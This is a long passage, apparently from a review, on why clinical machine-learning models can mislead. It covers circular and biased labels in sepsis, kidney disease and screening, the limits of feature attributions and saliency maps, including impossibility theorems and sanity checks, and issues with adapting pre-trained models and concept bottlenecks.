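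Circular models also fail when the input that defines the label is missing. In a parallel experiment, Hagmann and Riezler trained a network to find earlier patents relevant to a new one, and its inputs included the citations that defined relevance. It scored 100% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false hits. When they blanked out the citations, it scored 0%. A liver model that relies on bilirubin would have the same problem with a patient who has no bilirubin measurement, and if the measurement is available, a doctor can look up the grade in a table without the model.

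### Sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. No single test can settle whether a patient has it, so researchers usually label records with a consensus definition. Under Sepsis-3, published in 2016, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the total SOFA score rises by at least 2 points as a result. When researchers use a computer to apply the definition to old records, they count orders for antibiotics and body fluid cultures as a sign that doctors suspected an infection.

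*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies, 21 of which took their labels from rules like these. Nearly all the models used vital signs as inputs, and more than half used laboratory values.

The remaining study, *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues, 2019), describes how circularity arose in earlier models. Two of these, for example, used labels for an inflammatory syndrome that a patient has when at least two of four measurements are abnormal: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and white blood cell count. The models also received the same measurements as inputs.

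To avoid this, Schamoni and colleagues asked senior doctors in a surgical intensive care unit to record every day whether each patient had sepsis, using their own judgment instead of strictly following the guidelines. Agreement between pairs of doctors was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the doctors' labels and the Sepsis-3 labels was only 0.34 on a similar scale.

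*Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) then compared the rules with the doctors' diagnoses for more than 700 stays in the same unit. Sepsis-3 and an older definition each identified 67% to 69% of the stays in which the doctors diagnosed sepsis, and correctly cleared 94% of the others. Sensitivity was lower, at 53% to 57%, when a rule had to detect sepsis within the 24 hours before the first diagnosis. For sepsis that began during the stay, it was 29% to 38%.

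So if the doctors were right, a model that reproduced the Sepsis-3 labels perfectly would still have missed about a third of the stays with sepsis. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, since they agreed only slightly on whether an infection was suspected. The study also covers only one unit, and nearly half of its patients came from neurosurgery. But when two sets of labels disagree this much, at least one is a poor record of who has sepsis.

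The model trained on the doctors' labels also learned different patterns. SOFA treats a low platelet count as a sign of organ failure, but in the linear model that Schamoni and colleagues trained, a high count was among the strongest signs of coming sepsis. They regard this as a possible discovery and cite other research consistent with it. The same model gave a lower risk to patients with moderate chronic kidney disease. Schamoni and colleagues suggest a biological reason, but the pattern could also come from how the hospital treats these patients, as the lower risk for asthma patients did in Caruana's pneumonia data.

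Moor and colleagues are less worried about circularity. They point out that doctors also look at vital signs and laboratory results before they diagnose sepsis, so some circularity may remain. Nobody had measured how much it affects sepsis models, and early trials had reported fewer deaths with models whose developers did nothing about it. The trials are the strongest argument, because a model that saves lives is useful whatever its labels mean, but each trial is evidence only for the model it tested.

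### Kidney disease

Circularity is a form of data leakage, in which a model learns from information it wouldn't have when making a real prediction. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a survey that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, looked for leakage in 19 studies. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease mainly from creatinine in the blood, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter it, and albumin in the urine. Many of the studies also gave these measurements to the model. The review gives each study a leakage score:

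L = 2D + P + 2T

D is 1 if the inputs include a measurement that defines the disease and 0 otherwise. P runs from 0 to 2, depending on how closely other inputs track those measurements. T is 1 if an input dates from after the diagnosis. Reported accuracy averaged 95.48% in the 14 studies that scored 3 or more and 80.16% in the five that scored 2 or less.

Leakage may not explain all of this apparent inflation of 15 percentage points. Five studies is a small group, and one of them used urine albumin, which helps define the disease. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies, but none of the low-leakage studies, used the same public dataset of 400 patients, who may be easier to classify.

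Hossain and colleagues also ran a more direct test, training four models with and without the leaky inputs, which are the measurements that define the disease. Accuracy was already 92.5% to 97.5% without them. Adding them raised it to 98.75% to 100%, a gain of 1.25 to 7.5 points. All of these accuracies are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 test patients. If there were 80, each model classified one to six more patients correctly with the leaky inputs. Leakage probably does inflate the accuracies in this literature, but the review doesn't establish by how much.

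Leakage can also distort the explanations. Several of the studies list hemoglobin among the most important predictors, which makes it look like a risk factor. Hossain and colleagues point out that hemoglobin is physiologically tied to kidney function, so a low value may only reflect existing disease.

### A rule that misses more girls than boys

Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls have a condition. A questionnaire flags 90 of the boys and 60 of the girls, perhaps because its questions describe how the condition usually looks in boys. Researchers then train a model on the answers, using the questionnaire's result as the label, so the model learns to reproduce that result.

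| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the condition | 100 | 100 |
| Labeled positive by the questionnaire | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 60 |
| Agreement with the labels | 100% | 100% |
| True cases missed | 10% | 40% |

The model misses four times as many girls as boys, yet an auditor who compares it with the labels correctly finds no errors in either group. The explanation is also accurate and looks just as reassuring, because it shows that the model ignores sex and uses the same answers in the same way for everyone.

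More data of the same kind would only make the model copy the questionnaire more exactly. Removing the questionnaire answers from the inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because a model trained on other inputs would still learn to predict whom the questionnaire flags.

A model that flagged the same children plus 30 of the 40 girls whom the questionnaire missed would be better, but it would score worse, because those 30 girls would be counted as false alarms under the labels. A developer who chooses the model with the highest measured accuracy will therefore choose the one that copies the questionnaire.

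### Costs and X-ray reports as labels

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in a widely used commercial algorithm that helps health systems in the United States choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated the cost as a measure of illness. But Black patients have less access to care, and health systems spend less on them, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

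Correcting this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The researchers could see the problem because they could compare the scores with other evidence of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness.

Cost is a proxy label rather than a rule-derived one, because no fixed formula computes it from the model's inputs. Labels for medical images often fall between the two. A developer may need labels for hundreds of thousands of X-rays, far more than radiologists can easily provide by hand, so programs extract the labels from reports radiologists have already written.

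A well-known example is CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2019. Its labeling program uses hand-written rules to find phrases about 14 observations, such as fluid around the lungs. It marks the observation in each phrase as present, absent or uncertain, then combines these results into one label per observation.

The rule in this case labels each image from its report, while the model uses only the image, so the model can't copy the rule directly. It can still learn the rule's mistakes. If a report says "no change in the fluid on the left", a crude rule might take the "no" to mean that there is no fluid. The radiologist may also have left out a finding that everyone on the ward already knew about. To provide a better test, the CheXpert team asked radiologists to label a much smaller set of images directly.

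### When a rule makes a good label

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that outcomes based on clinical grading or documentation rules are legitimate to predict, as long as people take account of what the outcomes mean and when they are set. The clearest case is a forecast, such as whether a patient's creatinine will cross a threshold by tomorrow. A rule produces the label, but tomorrow's creatinine is not among the inputs, so the model has something real to predict.

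*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) accepts forecasts of this kind, but warns that they can still be circular. Measurements often change slowly, and many datasets fill gaps by carrying the last value forward. For example, if a patient's bilirubin is 2.4 in the morning and isn't tested again that day, the dataset also shows 2.4 in the evening, and a model can forecast the evening's liver grade just by reading the morning's result. A fair test would count only new measurements and check whether the model beats a forecast of no change.

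Sepsis-3 has a related problem with timing. Moor and colleagues calculate that measurements from up to 96 hours before the recorded onset can influence the label. A model that predicts sepsis a few hours before onset may therefore use some of the same measurements that determine the label. Moor and colleagues suspect that completely separating the model's inputs from those measurements would leave too few patients to study.

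A rule-derived label can also be useful when the measurements behind it are expensive or hard to get. Some of the low-leakage kidney studies left out the tests that define the disease and used facts such as age and high blood pressure. Such a model could help a clinic with little access to a laboratory decide whom to test first.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage by the time of the prediction, the patients it is for and its intended use, so the same input can leak in one task and not in another. Today's creatinine is circular as evidence that a patient has kidney disease today, but it is a good input for predicting whether the disease will get worse over the next year. Even then, correctly forecasting that a patient will cross a threshold shows only that the model can predict the crossing. Whether patients who cross it are ill still depends on the rule that sets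 the threshold.

### Independent diagnosis

Checking whether a rule identifies ill patients requires comparing it with diagnoses that clinicians made without using it. For autism, Ben Ammar and Karamti suggest a physician's diagnosis or a standard clinical assessment, such as a structured observation of the child or an interview with the parents. CLEAR-RD ends with a written statement naming the assessment a model would need to pass. Ben Ammar and Karamti also cite a study by Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025), which trained models on labels from the toddler questionnaire and tested them against clinicians' diagnoses in a separate group of children. The study found that even small subsets of the questions helped predict the diagnosis.

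The clinicians need to assess some of the patients whom the rule cleared. In the example of the boys and girls, clinicians who assess only the 150 flagged children will confirm every case and find nothing wrong with the rule.

Checking the unflagged children takes many assessments. Suppose the school also has 900 boys and 900 girls without the condition, and the questionnaire flags none of them. Then 10 of the 910 unflagged boys have the condition, as do 40 of the 940 unflagged girls. If clinicians assess 100 unflagged children of each sex at random, they can expect to find about one boy and four girls with the condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need to assess several hundred of each sex to be reasonably sure the difference is real.

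Independence is also a matter of degree. Assessors shouldn't know the questionnaire score, because it may influence their judgment. In intensive care, doctors can't diagnose sepsis without the measurements used in its definition. Some outcomes don't depend on a diagnosis. Schamoni and colleagues mention Caruana's pneumonia model as one that avoids circularity, because its label is death, which is not among its inputs. But as the asthma patients showed, deaths also depend on treatment.

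## Feature scores and heatmaps for opaque models

For a model that uses tabular data, the usual post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For images, it is a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts that supposedly influenced the output. Some methods for producing these explanations obey exact mathematical rules. Those rules are guarantees, but they don't cover what the model would do if one input were different, which clinicians often want to know.

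### SHAP by hand

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine revealing a patient's inputs to the model one at a time. At the start, the best guess at the output is the model's average over a set of past patients, the baseline. Each new input moves that average. The size of the move depends on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages the moves over every possible order:

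φ_j = E_X Σ_S w(S) × [f(x_S, x_j, X_rest) − f(x_S, X_j, X_rest)]

w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

Here φ_j is the attribution for input j, f is the model and p is the number of inputs. The patient's values are x, and those of a random baseline patient are X. S runs over every set of inputs without j, and w(S) is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

Take an invented model with two yes-or-no inputs. It predicts a 5% risk of death for a patient with neither problem, 10% with high lactate alone, 15% with low blood pressure alone and 40% with both. The baseline has equal numbers of all four kinds of patient. For a patient with both problems, the averages are:

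| Inputs revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| Lactate | 25% |
| Blood pressure | 27.5% |
| Both | 40% |

If lactate comes first, it adds 7.5 points and blood pressure then adds 15. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 and lactate then adds 12.5. The SHAP values are therefore (7.5 + 12.5)/2 = 10 points for lactate and (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5 points for blood pressure.

With a normal lactate, this patient's predicted risk would fall from 40% to 15%, a drop of 25 points, though a doctor might conclude that it would fall by only 10. The SHAP values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline contained only patients with neither problem, the same model and patient would give 15 points for lactate and 20 for blood pressure. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the patient with different people.

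With 97 inputs, as in eCARTv5, there are about 8 × 10^28 sets to consider for each input. The software can use exact shortcuts for some models, including trees, and estimates the values from a sample for others. The formula also mixes one person's values with another's, which can create impossible patients, such as one whose systolic pressure is below the diastolic. Another version of SHAP avoids this by averaging only over plausible combinations, but it can give a large attribution to an input that the model doesn't use.

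### LIME, gradients and heatmaps

LIME approximates the model near one patient with a simple weighted sum. It generates artificial patients close to the real one, runs the model on each, and finds the weights β that minimize

E[(β·x′ − f(x′))²] + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the squared error over the artificial patients x′, and the second is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The weights are the explanation, and they can change depending on how widely the artificial patients are spread.

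The gradient, ∂f/∂x_j, is the slope of the output as input j changes. An image has one slope per pixel, and the simplest saliency map displays these slopes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image to reduce speckle.

A gradient can be close to zero where the output has leveled off, even if the input made a large difference on the way there. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x̄, often an all-black image, to the actual input x:

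IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_j dα

Grad-CAM, a common choice for medical images, works on a late layer of an image network. This layer consists of coarse grids A_k, each of which records where some pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by α_k, the average gradient of the output with respect to that grid, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

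The software then stretches this small map over the full image. Occlusion is simpler, since it hides one patch at a time and records how the output changes.

### Completeness and linearity

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have two properties that made many researchers consider them more reliable than the alternatives. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define them as follows. A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline average:

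Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

In the example above, 10 + 12.5 = 40 − 17.5. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Together, these properties determine the attributions for a GAM without pair terms. Each input's attribution is the height of its curve at the patient's value, minus the curve's average height over the baseline. Someone who has the graphs can read the attributions from them.

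SHAP guarantees completeness for every model, patient and baseline, provided the software computes the values exactly. Integrated Gradients guarantees it for sufficiently smooth models. LIME, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM don't have this property. But completeness constrains only the sum of the feature scores, so individual scores can mislead even when the sum is correct.

### Two potassium models

Consider two invented models that predict the risk of death from potassium alone, in mmol/L:

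| Potassium | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 or less | 5% | 5% |
| 5.25 | 10% | 20% |
| 5.5 | 15% | 15% |
| 5.75 | 20% | 10% |
| 6.0 | 25% | 5% |

Model B's pattern is odd, but a model could learn it from a hospital that urgently treats everyone whose potassium is clearly high, much as the pneumonia models learned to associate asthma with lower risk.

Suppose every baseline patient has a potassium of 5.0 or less, so both models average 5% over the baseline. For a patient with a potassium of 5.5, both models predict 15%. Potassium is the only input, so any complete method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, must attribute 15 − 5 = 10 points to it under either model.

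Yet if the patient's potassium falls to 5.25 mmol/L, the predicted risk drops to 10% under model A and rises to 20% under model B. The gradient would have distinguished the models, since it is +20 percentage points per mmol/L for A and −20 for B.

An attribution of zero can also mislead. At a potassium of 6.0, model B predicts a 5% risk, the same as the baseline average, so potassium's attribution is zero. But a drop to 5.75 would double the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

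### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every complete and linear method. In their setup, the user tests two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one input moves within a distance δ of the patient's value. The first might be that the output rises and the second that it falls. The user sees only the attributions for this patient and uses a rule, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis.

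Specificity here is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing always gives two numbers that add up to 1. The main theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting it,

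specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof generalizes the potassium example. It starts with any model behavior near the patient and any target attribution. The model keeps that behavior inside the neighborhood and follows a straight line outside it. Changing the line's slope changes the model's average over the baseline, and at some slope the attribution must equal the target, by completeness. This works whether the model rises or falls near the patient, so a rising model and a falling one can have the same attribution, and no rule based only on the attribution can distinguish them.

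The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the patient's value, with some of the baseline outside the neighborhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include these patched-together ones, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Boosted trees such as eCARTv5 don't strictly qualify because their outputs change in steps, but redrawing the potassium models with steps gives the same result.

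One exception is a linear model, which most attribution methods describe correctly because its slope is the same everywhere. Another is a question about a small enough change, which can be answered with the gradient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail for tiny changes because they depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

The theorem also concerns the attributions for a single patient. Someone who calculated SHAP values at potassium levels of 5.25, 5.5 and 5.75 would see the two models differ, with 5, 10 and 15 points under model A and 15, 10 and 5 under model B. Doing so would in effect be querying the model at several levels.

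### How often attributions mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues give reason to doubt that attributions usually work, a possibility that a worst-case theorem leaves open. They consider a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models.

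They also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, picked 20 test cases, and moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. This showed whether raising the input raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They then checked how well the attributions predicted both results.

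SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the data were patient records (the tables covered wine, credit, chess, abalone and *E. coli* proteins), and each image test changed a single pixel, which is an unrealistic change for an X-ray. The results on tables are therefore more worrying for clinical models.

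### Randomization checks

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

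Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values changed as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

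*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the 2018 tests depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, even a poor map has little else to highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the 2018 tests is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

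Passing these checks is also weak evidence. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 study of photographs, calls a pass "a weak guarantee" because it shows only that the map depends on the model. One method, LeGrad, failed. When the researchers randomized the last block of the network, the predicted disease changed in a third to two thirds of images, but the correlation between LeGrad's maps before and after stayed above 0.93. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* reports similar checks on 47 patients and describes them as measures of internal consistency, not evidence that the maps find clinically meaningful structures.

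### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Another way to test a heatmap is to compare it with where a radiologist sees the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods this way on ten findings in the CheXpert collection. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the reference, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

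The main measure was intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The researchers also measured the hit rate, which is how often the map's hottest point fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower and its hit rate 29.4% lower than the second group's.

The averages cover results that varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56% better for consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material. For tubes and other support devices, the model's AUROC was 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregular findings, perhaps partly because its map was a 14 × 14 grid stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each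 cell covered roughly 140 × 140 pixels.

Other developers report better results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* gives an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images, and a hit rate of 91%.

A map's score, good or bad, doesn't establish whether the map is faithful. When a map misses the disease, it may correctly show that the model used something irrelevant, or the model may have used the disease and the map may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that their results can't distinguish these cases. They consider the second much worse, because a hospital could reject a sound model on the basis of a bad map. A map can also highlight a tumor that didn't affect the model's output, since tumors are often conspicuous.

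### Tests that hide part of the image

To test a map's faithfulness, researchers can hide the parts it ranks highest and see whether the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the result depends on how the parts are hidden. Their model classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They hid patches in order of importance, 5% at a time, and averaged the model's confidence across all steps. A low average means confidence fell quickly, as it should if the map ranks the patches well.

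| Order of hiding | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse, probably because the network had never seen black squares and they disrupted it wherever they were. When the researchers made the network skip the patches instead, all the methods beat the random order and two were clearly ahead. A hospital therefore learns rather little from a vendor who reports only one version of this test. The model was right on only 57% of test scans, so the methods may rank differently on a more accurate one.

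In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images. Developers often explain these answers with the model's attention weights, which control how much each patch of the image feeds into each word. The researchers covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and recorded how much the answer's margin over the alternative shrank. They then compared the resulting map with the attention map using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both maps rank the patches in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

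For MedGemma, a small open medical model, the correlation between attention and importance was −0.10, and for a fine-tuned version it was −0.17, so the patches with the most attention were, if anything, slightly less important than the rest. On a second collection of X-rays, the correlation was only about +0.06. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, reached +0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it had no image.

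Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that no attention or saliency method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the radiologists' outlines, while two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same protocol. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because one of those classifiers put only 21% of its map inside the outlines. It passed because its maps fit the correct outlines significantly better than shuffled outlines, and the vision-language models' best maps also fit the correct outlines somewhat better. The occlusion results are therefore a better reason than the low overlap to distrust the vision-language models' heatmaps.

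A larger benchmark supports that conclusion. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) first established which part of each X-ray mattered to the model. They kept a case only if the model's answer flipped when they used an image editor to remove the finding from the area experts had marked, and stayed the same when they edited the rest of the image. This left 3,940 cases across six small open models.

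None of the 11 existing methods tested reliably found the correct regions. On ImaGenome, one of the three X-ray collections, the best method was a form of gradient-weighted attention, with an average overlap of 39%. It reached that score by marking huge areas that included 99.9% of the correct region but were mostly other tissue.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, shows Grad-CAM maps beside maps from another method, XRAI. The two methods usually highlight similar regions but sometimes differ in how large or severe the abnormality appears. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had nearly equal faithfulness scores, yet their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different.

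A single method can also produce inconsistent heatmaps. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested two methods on 150 synthetic mammograms. Because the images were artificial, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose without harming anyone. The heatmaps changed notably when the researchers altered the dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Of the two methods, Ablation CAM matched the lesions better than Eigen CAM and seemed more faithful to the model.

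Retraining causes further disagreement when inputs are closely related, like chronic lung disease and home oxygen in the earlier points sheets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no feature ranking taken from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair of inputs. If a developer retrains the model from a different random start, the order of two correlated inputs can flip up to half the time. A hospital that sees lactate ranked above breathing rate may see the reverse after a routine update, with no change in the model's accuracy.

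Developers could find many of these problems by testing their explanations, but they often only inspect them by eye. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of models that detect illness from speech. Most relied on the researchers' own reading of the explanations, and none tested the explanations with clinicians or other users.

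### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient's score would stay above the alert threshold at every normal potassium level. Laboratories commonly report potassium to one decimal place, so the normal range of 3.5 to 5.0 contains 16 values. An auditor can run the model on all 16 with the patient's other inputs held fixed. The answer is guaranteed for this patient and this version of the model, and it requires no theory of attribution.

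An auditor who lowers the potassium value in a record to see how the model's output changes also has to recalculate any inputs that depend on potassium, such as its trend over the past day. The test shows only how the model responds to the new value. It doesn't show what would happen to the patient if a doctor lowered their potassium with treatment.

Testing several inputs at once takes more model runs because the number of combinations grows exponentially. For inputs that vary continuously, the auditor also needs a limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise it could spike between two runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and assume that the output can't change faster than the inputs do. With about 20,000 runs, a user can detect more than 90% of models whose output shifts by over 1% when the inputs change by 5%,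 with no false alarms. An auditor with a computer can easily do that many runs, though it would be a lot for a doctor at the bedside.

The same idea works for images if the question names a region. Xiong and colleagues built MedFocus, a tool that finds 11 anatomical regions in a chest X-ray, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It blanks out each region or group of regions in turn, measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes, and gives the region with the largest drop as the explanation. On the ImaGenome collection, its overlap with the marked areas was 54%, compared with 39% for the best older method. ImaGenome also supplied the list of regions, which probably helped. On another collection, where the marked areas were often much smaller than a lung, MedFocus scored 15% and plain occlusion 14%.

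### Attributions for debugging

Attributions are still useful to developers, who can follow them up. In the usual version of SHAP, an input that the model ignores always gets exactly zero. So if an exact calculation gives a patient's bed number 3 points, the model must use the bed number somewhere. This doesn't prove that the model uses it for inputs close to this patient's, and a score of zero wouldn't prove that the model ignores it, as we saw with potassium in model B.

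The developer can then change the bed number in every test record, count how many alerts appear or disappear, and retrain the model without that input. If none of the alerts change, the attribution was a false lead, and checking it took an hour or two. Saliency maps can suggest similar experiments. If a map highlights a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray, the developer can blank out the logo and run the image again. This works best when someone already suspects the logo, and shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to find.

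## Pre-trained models and the explanations they write

Few hospitals have enough data to train a large language or image model from scratch, so developers usually start with a model pre-trained on a broad collection of text or images and adapt it to a medical task. Such a model is at least as opaque as eCARTv5, but a language model can write out reasons for its answers. These reasons are easier to read than SHAP values, though no mathematical rule ties them to the output.

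### Adapting a pre-trained model

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes a typical network as two parts. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a task head turns the representation into a prediction. The simplest way to adapt a pre-trained model is to keep the encoder unchanged and train a new task head on medical labels.

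Developers can also adjust the encoder slightly. A popular method called LoRA keeps each original table of weights, W, and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used LoRA to adapt BioClinicalBERT, a language model pre-trained on clinical text, and trained only about 1% of its parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows hold 16,000 between them.

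Some developers leave the model's weights unchanged and supply documents with each question. SmartGuideline, a tool that MHRA discussed at another of its workshops, retrieves passages from British clinical guidelines and answers with citations. Reviewers found no major fabrications in 333 of its answers, compared with 6 in 80 answers from a GPT model without the tool. But SmartGuideline wrongly reported 35 times that it lacked the information to answer.

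None of these methods removes what the model learned earlier. Participants in the workshop worried about answers that are true but come from the model's general knowledge instead of the approved sources. Developers don't always release the training data, so outside reviewers often can't examine where that knowledge came from or which patient groups were rare in the data. If the data included exam questions or public X-rays later used to test the model, the test score may partly measure memory.

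Access to the weights is of limited help because a reviewer can compute every number in the representation but has no labels for what the numbers represent.

### A readable layer on an opaque encoder

Some systems put a readable model on top of an encoder. Suppose an encoder turns each chest X-ray x into 1,000 numbers, h₁(x) to h₁₀₀₀(x), and a logistic regression combines them:

log odds of pneumonia = b + Σ w_k h_k(x)

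A reviewer can read every weight. If w₄₁₂ is 0.3, raising h₄₁₂ by one while the other numbers stay the same always adds 0.3 to the log odds. This guarantee covers only the last step. The number h₄₁₂ might respond to cloudy lung tissue or to the make of the X-ray machine, and the logistic regression would look the same in either case.

The problem is easier to miss when the inputs to the readable part have familiar names. OncoFlow, a cancer treatment tool that the MHRA used as a case study, first uses language models and extraction rules to pull facts out of patient records and guidelines, then matches those facts to treatments. Clinicians see a series of clear steps. If the first stage misses a patient's kidney disease, the recommendation can be dangerous even if every later step is correct and readable.

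The same applies to the invented rule list for chest infections, which never gives a low grade to a patient whose record shows low oxygen. If a language model fills in the four inputs from nurses' notes, it might read "oxygen no longer low on 4 litres" as normal oxygen. The patient may then get a low grade, even though the proof about the rules still holds. A hospital has to compare the extracted inputs with clinicians' own readings of a sample of the same notes to find out how often the model makes such errors.

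### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models are meant to give the intermediate numbers a meaning. The network first predicts named concepts, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and then uses them to predict a diagnosis such as heart failure. Developers train it on images labeled with both the concepts and the diagnosis. A doctor can see which concepts led to the diagnosis and correct any that are wrong.

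This works as claimed only if each concept score contains no information beyond the concept. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the usual training method doesn't require this. It favors scores that contain enough information to recover the concept, so a score that encoded the whole image would also qualify.

Suppose two patients have enlarged hearts. One walked to the radiology department, and the network scores "enlarged heart" at 0.92. The other was too ill to leave bed and was imaged with a portable machine, which produces a different kind of image, so the network scores it at 0.98. Both scores correctly indicate an enlarged heart, but the task head can use the difference to assign the second patient a higher risk, and the explanation will attribute that risk to the heart.

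Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

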